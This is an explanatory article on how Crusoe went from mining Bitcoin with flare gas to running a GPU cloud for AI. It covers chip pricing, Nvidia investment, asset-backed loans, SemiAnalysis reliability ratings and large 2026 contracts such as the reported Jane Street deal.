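# Crusoe Cloud: how a Bitcoin miner became a GPU cloud for AI

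## From Bitcoin mining at oil wells to renting out GPUs, 2018 to 2023

Crusoe is an American company that builds data centers and rents out computing power for artificial intelligence. Its rental business, Crusoe Cloud, is a GPU cloud, which means customers use graphics processing units (GPUs) over the internet and pay by the hour or under contracts of months or years. GPUs do many calculations at once, which suits both training (building an AI model from data) and inference (running the finished model for its users). Chase Lochmiller and Cully Cavness, former schoolmates from Denver, started the company in 2018 as Crusoe Energy Systems. At first it mined Bitcoin next to oil wells, using natural gas that oil producers would otherwise have burned off. It opened the cloud in stages during 2022 and 2023 and announced the sale of the mining business in March 2025.

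### Turning flare gas into computing

An oil well brings up oil, water and natural gas together. After they are separated, trucks can take the oil to a refinery and the water to a treatment plant, but the gas needs a pipeline, and many remote wells have none. The operator could compress the gas into tanks and truck it out, but in an example Lochmiller gave in a podcast interview, Acquired's *Saving the Planet with Better AI Data Centers* (2023), that costs $5 per thousand cubic feet for gas that sells for $2. So the operator burns it at the well, which is called flaring. Some of the methane, a potent greenhouse gas, escapes unburned. Lochmiller put the share at 9 to 10 percent, while Cavness gave a lower average of about 7 percent in Kohler (2022), *Denver company that taps gas waste to mine bitcoin acquires manufacturer*.

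Cavness came from a family that had worked in oil and gas for three generations. According to Crusoe (2021), he encountered flaring as a finance executive at Highlands Natural Resources, a producer with wells in Colorado and Montana. Lochmiller had never set foot in an oil field. He had spent about ten years building statistical models to forecast stock prices, where the monthly power bill for the computers startled him, and had then helped build Polychain Capital, a cryptocurrency hedge fund. In 2018 he left to climb Mount Everest. After his return, the two men went on a climbing trip in Colorado and compared their problems. Computing was expensive partly because power was, and the gas was worthless because nobody near the well wanted it. Their solution was to "bring a market to the gas", as Lochmiller put it in McKinsey's *The AI infrastructure of the future*.

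Under the system they built, Digital Flare Mitigation, Crusoe signs an agreement to buy the gas, usually for one to five years. At the well, its equipment captures the gas before it reaches the flare and feeds it to generators or turbines. The electricity powers a nearby container full of computers, which connect to the outside world by satellite or fiber. Only data leaves the site, which is far easier to move than gas or power.

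The equipment had to be portable because a well's output falls over time. Kohler said units stayed at a site for roughly one to three years, and Lochmiller said a crew could move a whole mining site and have it running again in a day. Sites ranged from about 2 megawatts to about 30. Lochmiller used those numbers to explain why nobody had put an aluminum smelter, for example, beside the flares. A smelter, he said, might need 500 megawatts in one place for decades.

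### Why Bitcoin came first

Bitcoin miners compete for a reward by trying to add the next block of transactions to a shared ledger. Each machine repeats a short calculation with slightly different inputs until a machine somewhere in the world finds a result that meets the network's target. Mining requires sending and receiving hardly any data, and a machine that stops for an hour loses only that hour's chances of winning.

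That made mining a good fit for an oil field. Crusoe's first sites used satellite links with a delay of about 700 milliseconds, far too slow for most internet services. The company measured the resulting disadvantage in the race for new blocks at about 0.15 percent, much less than it saved on energy. The figure seems plausible, since a new block appears about every ten minutes and 0.7 seconds is 0.12 percent of that.

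Mining also meant that the founders did not have to find customers. Crusoe mined on its own account, so it could earn money from the day a container started up. In a profile that Crusoe (2021) posted on its website, Lochmiller recalled that its first partner, a small oil company, did not mind what happened to the gas as long as Crusoe handled it responsibly and saved the company the cost of transporting it. "Bitcoin made this possible," he told Acquired. A cloud would have required the oil company and AI customers to agree at the same time and then wait, but the oil company wanted its flare gone immediately and AI customers had no use for a service that would be ready in five years.

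In Madrona's *The Infrastructure of Intelligence*, an interview recorded after Crusoe had become a builder of very large AI data centers, Lochmiller said an AI cloud had been his "big ambition and goal" from the outset. Founders tend to remember their plans as more direct than they were, but a document from the time partly supports him. *Crusoe's Climb*, an account by Bain Capital Ventures, one of the company's first investors, quotes Bain's own memo of July 2018. The memo describes a company that would begin with cryptocurrency and might later find other uses for its computers, including "AI/ML model training via GPUs". The investors saw AI as a bonus and invested for the mining, and some of them later asked Lochmiller why he would not stick to the Bitcoin business when it was going so well.

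### What a cloud needed that a miner did not have

Crusoe could not use its mining machines for AI, so it had to buy new ones. The mining machines contain application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips wired to perform only the calculation used in Bitcoin mining, which makes them far better at mining than GPUs. A GPU can do any work that splits into many parallel calculations, including multiplying large tables of numbers, which makes up most of AI training.

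The mining sheds were also unsuitable. Lochmiller compared the cheapest kind to a chicken coop, cooled by air passing through and able to tolerate dirt. It cost perhaps $200,000 per megawatt, compared with $10 million to $15 million for the most reliable data centers. He thought something between the two would be adequate for AI training. Still, a single server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, the model in demand by 2023, needs about 12 kilowatts, while a whole rack in a traditional data center gets about seven. Crusoe chose 50-kilowatt racks for its cloud.

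Crusoe also had to replace the satellite link. Mining could run on 25 megabits per second, but for the cloud Lochmiller spoke of 100 gigabits, four thousand times as much. That meant leasing fiber from telecom companies and sometimes digging the last stretch of trench to the site. It also meant bringing in cables by separate routes, so that customers would stay connected if a farmer plowed through one. Distance did little harm to training, because a run lasts hours, days or weeks, and an extra 10 to 50 milliseconds of latency makes no practical difference.

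Inside the building the demands were stricter, and Crusoe needed networking, software and storage that had no counterpart in mining. A large model does not fit on one server, so the GPUs have to exchange data constantly while they train it. Crusoe used InfiniBand, fast networking sold by Nvidia, which lets a GPU in one server pass data straight into the memory of a GPU in another. It also added software to divide the servers among customers and keep each customer's network private, much of it adapted from open-source projects, and used a storage system from a company called Lightbits.

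Crusoe had learned in the oil field how to find cheap power, generate it on site and put up modular buildings quickly. It also had experience borrowing against equipment. Upper90, a credit fund that had financed its mining business since 2019, later lent it money for GPUs.

In November 2021, Crusoe began offering space in its modules in North Dakota and Montana to customers who would bring their own computers (Crusoe, 2021). The modules had backup power, fire suppression, dust-proof entrances and a fiber connection with microwave as a backup. Crusoe was thus learning to run a data center beside an oil well before it took on running the customers' machines too.

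### The alpha version and the money of 2022

On April 21, 2022, Crusoe announced a Series C round of $350 million in equity, led by the climate investor G2 Venture Partners, along with credit lines expandable up to $155 million. The headline total of $505 million therefore included credit that Crusoe might not use. By then the company had 86 data centers running on flare gas, up from a little over 40 the previous September.

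The same announcement introduced the cloud in an alpha version, an early release for a limited group of testers. It offered virtual machines with two kinds of Nvidia chip, the A100, which was widely used to train AI at the time, and the A40, which Nvidia aimed largely at graphics work. The service was meant for heavy computing in general, and Crusoe listed graphical rendering first among its uses, followed by AI research, machine learning, computational biology, drug discovery and simulation. The financing was weighted toward the older business. The credit was for energy systems at flare sites, and Crusoe said the equity would pay for large-scale Bitcoin mining as well as cloud computing.

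The first machines were a small group of A100 servers in a container in Montana. Bhargava (2025), a senior engineer at the company, writes in *The Crusoe Cloud origin story* that operations began in "mid-2022", but the alpha was already offering A100s in April. Bhargava also recalls that demand far outpaced supply but gives no figures, and with so few GPUs and so little bandwidth, it would not have taken many users to use all the capacity. According to Bain Capital Ventures, the first customers were university research labs, at MIT and elsewhere, whose work included simulating the universe.

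In June 2022 Crusoe bought Easter-Owens Electric, a family firm from the Denver area that had been building Crusoe's modular data centers since 2020. The deal brought about 70 employees to a company of 172, along with 87,322 square feet of leased buildings. MCJ's *Inside Crusoe's Rise as a Leading AI Infrastructure Builder*, a newsletter piece based on a 2025 interview with Cavness, attributes the move into manufacturing to the cooling, networking and power demands of GPUs. In 2023, though, Lochmiller said that Crusoe had become the firm's largest customer through its mining containers, that the owner wanted to sell, and that making the containers in-house would save the supplier's margin. He added that the factory let Crusoe try out new designs for the cloud. His account fits the timing better, because Crusoe then had about 100 flare-gas data centers in the field and its cloud was still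 in alpha.

A cloud needs salespeople, which Crusoe had not needed when it mined only for itself. On October 5 Crusoe (2022) announced that it had hired Fiaz Mohamed from Amazon Web Services, the largest general-purpose cloud, where he had worked on finding customers for GPU computing. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. Crusoe's founders therefore had the idea for the cloud, the GPUs, the factory and the head of sales before the AI boom began.

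### When the cloud opened to the public

Crusoe Cloud's opening date is hard to establish, partly because it kept changing. In September 2021 the cloud was in a private test, with a public test due by October. In April 2022 Crusoe promised a public launch "later this year", and on October 19, 2022, it was still promising to "fully launch" the service later that year.

Crusoe seems to have missed that date. Its environmental and social report (Crusoe, 2024) dates the formal launch to 2023, after private alpha and beta versions in 2022 and 2023, and the founders don't name a month in their letter for the report. There was apparently no launch announcement, because Crusoe's dated list of company news, which includes new hires and prizes, has no entry for one in 2022 or 2023. Outside users were on the service by spring 2023. Crusoe published an article about its work with Together, an AI startup,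 on April 20 and one about physicists at MIT on June 6, though either could have been using the beta. By mid-August, Lochmiller was sending podcast listeners to the cloud's website for machine types and prices.

At most, the evidence shows that Crusoe Cloud opened during 2023, probably by August. Even then it may not have been open to everyone, because in October the company was still telling interested customers to "request access". Crusoe did not declare "general availability", the software industry's term for a finished product open to all customers, until *Empowering the AI revolution* (2024), dated December 12. Profiles that put the launch in 2022, such as *Crusoe* (Segal, Anderson and Aggarawal, 2025), are describing the alpha in Montana.

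### October 2023

By the time the cloud opened, ChatGPT had set off a scramble to train and run language models, and Nvidia could not supply enough GPUs. "It is a rush right now," Lochmiller said in August 2023, agreeing with one of the Acquired hosts that customers would be glad to get any available GPUs.

Crusoe changed how it described its cloud as the market changed. On October 17, the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE, 2023) announced that Crusoe had chosen its Cray supercomputers for a cloud now marketed primarily for generative AI. Six days later, Crusoe (2023) announced what it called a significant expansion of the cloud, with H100 GPUs and a $200 million loan commitment to buy more chips. It listed training large language models, inference and generative AI first among the cloud's uses. Rendering, which had topped the list eighteen months earlier, now appeared only as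 a mention of graphics under one of the lesser chips. New cloud sites followed in December in Culpeper, Virginia, and in Houston.

Segal and colleagues date the company's turn from mining to AI to 2023, and the October announcement is the clearest sign of it. But in August of that year, Lochmiller still had "very big plans" for Bitcoin mining machines, which he wanted to install next to the AI data centers to use any power the GPUs didn't need.

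## Whether cheap energy or access to chips made the cloud competitive

Most of Crusoe's competitors rented out the same Nvidia chips, so it needed another way to stand out, and it chose energy. Lochmiller describes an "energy-first" approach of finding power that few others want, putting the computers next to it and building quickly. Segal and colleagues largely agree, writing that Crusoe avoids grid prices and transmission costs and so can charge less than the big general-purpose clouds.

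A skeptic would say that electricity has little to do with how competitive Crusoe's cloud is, because a GPU cloud wins customers by getting Nvidia chips while they are scarce, borrowing the money to pay for them and keeping them running. If so, a company with ordinary power and good contacts at Nvidia would have done about as well. Both explanations are probably partly true, but we can roughly estimate how much each advantage is worth.

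### The chips on offer, 2022 to 2026

Once Crusoe offered A100s and A40s in 2022, customers no longer had to bring their own machines. The October 2023 expansion made large training runs possible. Crusoe had connected some of its H100 and A100 clusters with Quantum-2, a newer generation of Nvidia's InfiniBand, so a customer could spread one model across many servers (Crusoe, 2023). The L40S, a cheaper chip for inference and graphics, was still due "soon", and the GPUs that Crusoe planned to buy with its new loan were to reach customers in the first quarter of 2024.

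Nvidia announced its Blackwell generation in March 2024. By October 2025, Segal and colleagues had reported liquid-cooled Blackwell hardware, including GB200 NVL72 racks, at Crusoe's site in Iceland. Each rack links 72 GPUs as tightly as an older server links eight, so a model too big for one server can run inside one rack without using the slower network between machines. In September 2026, Crusoe published results from the GB200 racks in MLPerf, an industry speed test, which are better evidence that the machines work than a launch announcement.

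By October 2026, Crusoe had a public hourly price for the B300, an improved Blackwell chip. It is unclear whether Crusoe also rents out the GB300, the rack version. In November 2026, Crusoe's price page advertised Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, but customers may not have been using it yet.

The table gives Crusoe's on-demand prices per GPU-hour, which apply to customers without a long-term contract. The 2025 prices come from Mashiana's *FAQ* page on Crusoe's support site, and the 2026 prices come from Runpod, a competitor.

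| GPU | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L40S | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| Nvidia A100 (SXM version) | $1.95 | $2.30 |
| AMD MI300X | $3.45 | $3.45 |
| Nvidia H100 | $3.90 | $4.50 |
| Nvidia H200 | $4.29 | $5.40 |
| Nvidia B200 | not listed | $8.50 |
| Nvidia B300 | not listed | $9.60 |

In November 2026, Crusoe's page still listed the old H100 and H200 prices alongside the new ones, so the increases may not apply to every offer. Even so, any price increase is unusual for a three-year-old chip, and the most likely reason is the shortage. *ClusterMAX 3.0*, a survey of GPU clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that "GPU supply has gone to zero" (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026).

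### Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia supplies most of Crusoe's chips and owns part of the company. It invested in Crusoe's funding rounds of 2024 ($600 million), 2025 ($1.38 billion) and September 2026 ($3.9 billion). In June 2026, Crusoe announced that Nvidia had recognized it as an "Exemplar Cloud", a status based on performance.

The objection to such investments is that Nvidia is funding its own customer. Crusoe can spend the money on Nvidia chips, which makes demand look stronger than it is. If the AI market shrank, Nvidia's sales and the value of its stake would fall together. The arrangement might also give Crusoe higher priority for chips than its business deserves.

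The usual reply is that the supplier's stake is small and that the customer's revenue comes from outsiders who really want the computing. Crusoe's 2026 round partly supports this. *Crusoe raises $3.9bn and starts trucking data centres to spare power* (Dina, 2026) reports that three other investors led the round and that Nvidia was one of 38 that took part, though the size of each investment is not public. Crusoe was also offering H100s more than a year before the 2024 round and bought at least some of them through HPE, so it did not need Nvidia's investment to get them. This evidence does not rule out favorable treatment by Nvidia since then.

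Crusoe probably doesn't depend entirely on Nvidia, because it also rents out chips from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor. It offers AMD's MI300X and has deployed the newer MI355X, "despite counting Nvidia as a key investor", as Nanos, Nishball and Patel (2025) write in their review of Crusoe for SemiAnalysis. Crusoe's MLPerf results of September 2026 included a cluster of MI355X chips.

Rental prices suggest that AMD has reduced the dependence on Nvidia only a little. The MI300X has 192 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, so it can hold a much larger model, but it rents for less. Its price also stayed the same while Nvidia's rose. Software probably explains much of the gap. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a survey of 84 clouds, found that companies offering both brands ran their AMD service much less well, often without detailed monitoring or automatic repair.

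### Borrowing against the GPUs

Crusoe had to pay for the chips before customers paid to use them. The $200 million that Upper90 committed in October 2023 was an asset-backed loan, which lets the lender take particular property, such as the GPUs or the customers' rental contracts, if the borrower stops paying. The founders don't have to give up shares for such a loan. In 2025 Crusoe announced another credit facility from Upper90, for $225 million. Both figures are limits, so Crusoe may have borrowed less.

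A rough example shows why a lender would agree to a loan secured by the chips. If an H100 costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, $200 million buys 5,000 of them. If Crusoe rents each one out 80 percent of the time at $3.90 an hour, each brings in about $27,000 a year and recovers its purchase price in about a year and a half, before running costs and interest. At $2.00 an hour, that takes almost three years. By then Nvidia will have released at least one better generation, and the chips will be worth much less. The lender's risk therefore depends on rental prices as well as on Crusoe.

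### What cheap power saves

Nvidia rates its own eight-GPU H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, below the 12 kilowatts Lochmiller mentioned in 2023. Nvidia's figure comes to about 1.3 kilowatts per GPU, or 1.5 with cooling, so each GPU uses roughly 1.5 kilowatt-hours per hour of rental.

Suppose Crusoe pays 3 cents per kilowatt-hour at a site with surplus power, while a competitor pays 8 cents. Crusoe spends 4.5 cents on electricity to run one GPU for an hour, and the competitor spends 12. The difference of about 8 cents is roughly 2 percent of the $3.90 to $4.50 Crusoe charges for that hour. SemiAnalysis put market rents for an H100 between $2.00 and $2.82 in March 2026, and even at $2.00 the saving is under 4 percent.

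The price of power matters much more in Bitcoin mining. Suppose a mining machine earns 12 cents of Bitcoin for each kilowatt-hour it uses. If power costs 8 cents, the miner keeps 4 cents, and if it costs 3 cents, the miner keeps 9. The cheaper power more than doubles what is left to cover the machine and other costs. The rented H100 earns at least $2.60 per kilowatt-hour, so the same 5-cent saving is less than 2% of its revenue. Crusoe's skill at getting cheap power therefore mattered far less, relative to revenue, once it was renting out GPUs.

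Spread over four years, a $40,000 GPU costs $1.14 an hour, nearly ten times the competitor's electricity bill. Segal and colleagues write that the average AI data center spent as much as 60 percent of its budget on power as of January 2024. That could be right for a company that owns only the building and whose tenants bring their own chips, but it can't be right for one that also buys the GPUs.

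Other costs can easily outweigh the power saving, which is about $660 per GPU over a year of continuous use. Crusoe would save as much by borrowing the $40,000 for each GPU at an interest rate 1.6 percentage points lower.

Competitors' prices don't suggest that cheap energy matters much either. In June 2026, gpu-cost.pages.dev's *Crusoe vs Lambda* listed an H100 at $3.90 an hour from Crusoe and $3.29 from Lambda, a GPU cloud with no energy business. The same site's *CoreWeave GPU rental pricing* listed one at $6.16 from CoreWeave, the best-known specialist GPU cloud. Large customers negotiate, so the real gaps are smaller, but SemiAnalysis knew of several cases in which CoreWeave charged 10 to 15 percent more than Crusoe and similar rivals for managed clusters. At Crusoe's listed price, that is about 40 to 60 cents per GPU-hour, which customers were willing to pay for better service.

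The saving still adds to profit. If a cloud makes 40 cents of profit on a GPU-hour, saving 8 cents raises that profit by a fifth. This may help explain how Crusoe could afford to grow, but it doesn't explain why customers came. On its price page, Crusoe attributes its good value to "AI-optimized hardware and lightweight virtualization" and does not mention energy.

### Getting power sooner

Speed is a much stronger argument for Crusoe than cheap power. A GPU left in a warehouse for a month for lack of electricity loses about $2,800 in rent at $3.90 an hour, which is more than cheap power would save in four years. A company paying a high price for power would still make more money than one with cheap power if it could start a few weeks earlier.

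Some evidence suggests that Crusoe builds quickly. Lochmiller said suppliers quoted up to 100 weeks for switchgear, the equipment that controls and distributes a data center's power. Crusoe set up its own factory and now makes switchgear in 22 weeks. Segal and colleagues report that Crusoe had a power plant and substation running in under six months at Abilene, Texas, where it built a very large data center used by OpenAI. They also report that it can deliver Spark, its factory-built modular data center, in as little as three months.

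These figures come mostly from Crusoe and tend to show it at its best. The 100 weeks is the longest time quoted, not the average. Dina repeats the company's statement that Spark cuts on-site construction from years to weeks, but that comparison excludes the time in the factory and the wait for chips.

It is also unclear how much Crusoe Cloud's customers benefited from this speed. Crusoe built Abilene for Oracle, which leases it, not for Crusoe Cloud. The cloud's GB200 racks are in Iceland, in a data center owned by another company, atNorth. Crusoe may have made that arrangement quickly, but any cloud company with enough money could have made a similar one.

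Crusoe's experience with energy became more valuable after its cloud was already established. In 2023 customers were waiting for H100s, and an early power connection would have been little use without chips. By 2025 Segal and colleagues were listing power and permits as bottlenecks along with hardware.

Spark may bring that experience back to the cloud. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so it can be done at small sites. "You don't actually need an Abilene to do that," Lochmiller told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Dina. Some units already run in Reno, Nevada, on solar panels and used batteries from cars. Crusoe expects a plant outside Denver to eventually produce as much as a gigawatt of units a year.

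### Reliability and the SemiAnalysis ratings

The best outside evidence on how well Crusoe's cloud works comes from ClusterMAX, a rating system that SemiAnalysis launched in March 2025. Crusoe received Gold, the second-highest grade. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* also lists Nebius, Oracle, Azure, Together AI and LeptonAI in Gold, with Amazon Web Services in Silver and Google Cloud in Bronze.

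To rate clouds, SemiAnalysis rents machines, runs real workloads on them and interviews customers. By the second edition of its ratings, in November 2025, it judged clouds on ten criteria: security, lifecycle (how easy it is to start, expand and leave), orchestration (the software that assigns work to machines), storage, networking, reliability, monitoring, pricing, partnerships and availability. Electricity cost is not a criterion, though it could affect pricing. Investment from Nvidia or AMD counts under partnerships, so a good rating partly reflects the access to chips that skeptics consider decisive.

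Hardware failures are expensive because the GPUs in a training run depend on each other's results, so when one fails, the whole job usually stops. The customer has to go back to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, and repeat the work done since then. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) estimates the lost time by adding the time to notice the failure, half the interval between checkpoints, the time to replace the machine and the time to restart. It then multiplies the total by the number of GPUs and the hourly price per GPU.

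In one of their examples, a Gold cloud takes 15 minutes to notice a failure and 15 to replace the machine, while a Silver cloud takes an hour for each. For a job on 4,096 GPUs at $4 per GPU-hour, with hourly checkpoints and 10 to 15 minutes to restart, one failure would cost about $19,000 at the Gold cloud and $45,000 at the Silver one. Cheap power would take three and a half days to save the difference on the same GPUs. At the failure rate they assume for Gold clouds, a job this size would fail about four times a day.

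Customers can reduce the damage with spare machines and software that keeps a job going after a failure. With these measures included, Nanos and colleagues estimate that a large training cluster costs 15 percent more in total at a Silver cloud than at a Gold one charging the same GPU price. For inference on single servers, the gap is under 1 percent because other servers take over the failed one's requests. These estimates use assumptions informed by tests and interviews rather than measured failure rates. But even a 5 percent gap for training would be more than twice the saving from cheap power.

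Crusoe's record on reliability is mixed. Nanos, Nishball and Patel kept Crusoe's rating at Gold in November 2025 but warned that it might fall to Silver. Crusoe's new system for sharing a cluster among researchers lacked basic tools such as a text editor and Python, and they judged it unusable for labs of more than about ten people. They also ran into driver errors and storage that disconnected at random. Customers who had tried the Iceland site before March 2025 described frequent network dropouts, and Crusoe eventually had to clean 20,000 fiber ends that were full of dust and debris, which some people said was volcanic ash. The reviewers were more worried about staff. Many of the best engineers had quit, and the reviewers thought the cloud division had too many middle managers.

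Crusoe still had a Gold rating in April 2026, but it fell two grades to Bronze in the third edition of SemiAnalysis' ClusterMAX ratings on September 23. *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* defines the grades for the previous edition, in which Bronze was the lowest that SemiAnalysis would recommend. The grades are relative, and SemiAnalysis had raised its standards, with only 19 of 77 clouds earning Bronze or better. Even so, Nebius rose to Platinum and Lambda kept its Silver.

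Crusoe named SemiAnalysis as one of its new investors six days before the downgrade. A reviewer that owns shares in a company has an incentive to rate it favorably, so the investment is no reason to distrust the Bronze rating, though any future upgrade would deserve closer scrutiny.

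## How large the cloud is beside Crusoe's data center construction

In September 2026, Crusoe Cloud received its Bronze rating and its largest contract, reportedly worth $13 billion. By then Crusoe was better known for building data centers that other companies use. Which business looks larger depends on whether we compare electricity, signed contracts or revenue, and Crusoe usually announces these figures for the whole company.

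### Renting out chips and building for others

Crusoe owns and runs the GPUs that its cloud customers rent. In its construction business, it finds a site, arranges the power and puts up the buildings, and a large technology company then moves in with its own chips.

The best-known example is the campus in Abilene, Texas. Oracle leases it for 15 years, supplies the chips, and rents the computing to OpenAI. Dina reports that Crusoe says OpenAI trained its Astra model there. Sacra, a research firm that estimates the finances of private companies, says in its profile of Crusoe that Crusoe and its partners set up a $15 billion joint venture for the 1.2-gigawatt campus. Gardizy reported in *JPMorgan to Lend More Than $7 Billion For OpenAI Data Center* that JPMorgan alone agreed to lend more than $7 billion.

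That comes to about $12.5 million per megawatt, without the chips. A megawatt can run about 670 H100s, using the earlier estimate of 1.5 kilowatts each. At $40,000 apiece, they would cost another $27 million. A cloud provider therefore needs roughly three times as much capital per megawatt as a landlord. It also collects much more revenue, because it charges for the chips as well as the building.

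The two businesses overlap only partly, because Crusoe rents space for some of its cloud. One site where it rents space, the atNorth campus in Iceland, has about 57 megawatts in total, less than 5 percent of Abilene's capacity.

### The case that Crusoe is mainly a builder

In June 2026, Crusoe (2026) reported 4.9 gigawatts under contract across both businesses. It was working on five campuses for large technology companies: Abilene, a 900-megawatt campus next to it for Microsoft, two more in Texas and one in Missouri. In November, Crusoe reported a total of more than 6 gigawatts. By then it was also developing a campus for Google near Amarillo, Texas, and had sold Google a site in Wyoming. Neither total shows the cloud's share, but judging by the named campuses, most of the electricity is almost certainly for other companies' chips.

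SemiAnalysis saw the change as Crusoe's second pivot, after its move from Bitcoin mining to an AI cloud. In November 2025, Nanos, Nishball and Patel wrote that the company seemed to be turning from a cloud provider into a builder of data centers "while trying to keep the Neocloud business alive". (A neocloud is a cloud company that specializes in GPUs.) They feared that losing good engineers could eventually end Crusoe's cloud business. The press was also paying more attention to its data centers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Partner Crusoe Valued at $10 Billion in New Funding Round* (2025) introduced the company by its data center complex in Texas.

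### The case that the cloud is a major business

Crusoe's estimated revenue gives a different impression. Asplund, in *Crusoe at $276M revenue*, published by Sacra, put it at $276 million for 2024, with $152 million from mining and $124 million from the cloud. Cloud revenue had grown 460 percent in a year, which implies about $22 million in 2023. Mining revenue grew 17 percent, so the cloud was on course to overtake it even if Crusoe had kept both businesses.

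In an example from Sacra's profile, a customer pays about $2.23 million to rent 100 H100s for a year, including storage and support. At that rate, Sacra's estimate of $124 million equals the income from roughly 5,600 H100s rented all year. But in late 2023, Lochmiller told The Information, a technology news outlet, that Crusoe would have around 20,000 H100s available in the coming months. Either the chips arrived late, many of them stood idle, or Sacra's estimate is too low.

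The only figures for 2025 are forecasts, and they differ. Segal and colleagues gave $998 million, citing Sacra, but Sacra's profile now gives about $500 million. Both sources attribute much of the expected growth to Crusoe's part in Stargate, the OpenAI data center program that includes Abilene.

Crusoe has published growth rates for the cloud, but not the amounts behind them. Menard (2026) writes in *Building the world's favorite AI cloud* that the cloud's annual recurring revenue, which projects customers' current payments over a year, grew 150 percent in 2025. If the cloud started 2025 at a rate of $124 million, it ended the year at about $310 million, and probably higher, since a fast-growing business ends a year well above its average for that year. Sacra expected Abilene, Crusoe's most famous building project, to bring the company $250 million in 2026. On these rough numbers, the cloud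 was earning at least as much as Abilene.

Menard also reports that the value of newly added contracts was about 17 times the previous year's. A few very large contracts can produce such a jump. Crusoe had said earlier that cloud bookings for the first three quarters of 2025 were up about fivefold. If the two measures are comparable, some of the biggest deals must have come in the last quarter.

### The early customers

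The cloud's early customers were mostly AI startups and research groups. The startups included Together AI, which hosts open models and rents out GPUs itself; Codeium, a maker of coding tools that later became Windsurf; and Playground, which makes an image generator. Segal and colleagues say such companies used Crusoe for training and inference, but don't specify which company did which. They describe the work of MIT, Sony and the data company Databricks as a mix of experiments and services already in use.

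More specific accounts are scarce. Apart from the MIT researchers who simulated the universe, the clearest example is Sony. According to Sacra's profile, Sony used a dedicated installation for GT Sophy, its research project on an AI that races cars in the video game Gran Turismo.

Crusoe says it won about 70 percent more new customers in 2025 than in 2024. Menard's list of customers for 2025 includes Fireworks, which sells inference; Cursor, which makes coding tools; and 1X, which builds humanoid robots. Being on the list doesn't show how many GPUs a company rented. Some of the demand came from Crusoe's competitors, such as Fireworks and Together AI.

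### The contracts of September 2026

In September 2026, Crusoe announced a deal with Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. According to ServerNews' Russian-language report *Crusoe предоставит инфраструктуру и ПО для Perplexity* (2026), Crusoe is contracted to supply dedicated clusters of GB300 racks, on which Perplexity will train models. Perplexity will then offer those models to its users through Crusoe's managed inference service, in which Crusoe runs the models and manages the machines.

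The companies did not disclose the price. Perplexity does not rely on Crusoe alone, since it is also a large customer of Amazon Web Services and has a deal with Microsoft. Axios' *Perplexity inks deal to use CoreWeave's data centers* (2026) reported that it had also signed a multiyear contract with CoreWeave in March for inference on dedicated Blackwell clusters. A Perplexity vice president said that Crusoe gave the company better access to GB300 chips, which fits the earlier evidence that customers choose a cloud largely for its chips.

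Crusoe's contract with Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, is for inference. ServerNews' *Crusoe подписала соглашение с Thinking Machines Lab на $65 млн* (2026) values it at $65 million a year. Thinking Machines supplies the models, including its own Inkling family and versions of the open GLM models, and sets the requirements. Crusoe runs the models on dedicated B200 servers and guarantees a service level.

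Crusoe said the deal took managed inference past $100 million in contracted annual revenue, less than a year after the service opened in November 2025. If the $65 million is for one year, a single customer accounts for as much as two-thirds of the total.

Jane Street's contract is far larger. The firm trades securities with its own money and uses GPUs for work such as pricing models and the search for trading signals. Bloomberg reported on September 3 that Jane Street had agreed to pay Crusoe about $13 billion over five years for GPU clusters to train and run AI models. Reuters reported that the figure came from unnamed people familiar with the deal and that neither company responded immediately when asked about it (*Crusoe signs $13 billion AI cloud deal with Jane Street*, 2026). The chips, sites and delivery dates are unknown.

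ServerNews' *Crusoe заключила крупнейшую за свою историю облачную сделку с Jane Street* (2026), citing Bloomberg, calls the Jane Street deal Crusoe's largest cloud contract so far. Crusoe's big deals with Oracle, Microsoft and Meta were for data center space, so the Jane Street deal is the best evidence that Crusoe can also sell its cloud on a very large scale. But Jane Street, like Perplexity, has another supplier. It signed a $6 billion contract with CoreWeave.

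Spread evenly over five years, $13 billion is $2.6 billion a year, about 21 times the cloud's estimated revenue in 2024. At $4 per GPU-hour, that annual sum would pay for about 74,000 GPUs running all the time. If each needed 2 kilowatts with cooling, they would draw about 150 megawatts, an eighth of Abilene's capacity.

### Borrowing against Jane Street's payments

At $40,000 each, 74,000 GPUs would cost Crusoe about $3 billion, and newer chips cost more than $40,000. Bloomberg reported in late August that Crusoe was seeking a loan to buy chips, backed by its contracts with Jane Street. The Next Web's *Jane Street signs $13bn five-year AI cloud deal with Crusoe* noted that Crusoe was thus offering the agreement as collateral before the public knew about it.

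CoreWeave raised $8.5 billion this way in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). The customer's payments cover the loan, so the lender considers the customer's finances as well as the borrower's, and a customer with good credit can make the loan cheaper. Jane Street has one advantage over an AI startup as a customer, because it can pay the bill with money from trading and does not need to sell an AI model.

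If Jane Street stopped paying, Crusoe would still owe the lender. Depending on the contract, it could pursue Jane Street for the money, and it could look for new customers for the GPUs. During a shortage like the one in 2026, it might find them quickly. But if rents had halved, the same GPUs would bring in $1.3 billion a year instead of $2.6 billion, while the debt stayed the same. A large fall is possible, since Segal and colleagues say some rents had dropped from $8 an hour to $2 by 2025. They also expected Crusoe's interest payments to reach nearly $300 million a year by the end of 2025, more than its estimated revenue for 2024.

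If Crusoe then missed its own payments, the lender could take the collateral. The terms of the proposed loan are not public, but *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes how this works in a $5 billion debt deal for the AI company xAI. The lenders may take over its cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis and rent it out until they have their money back. McNulty doubts they would want to, because hardware in a cluster that size fails constantly and much of its value depends on a skilled team that could leave. Lenders to Crusoe would have the same problem, and the contract is valuable to them partly because it makes a takeover less likely.

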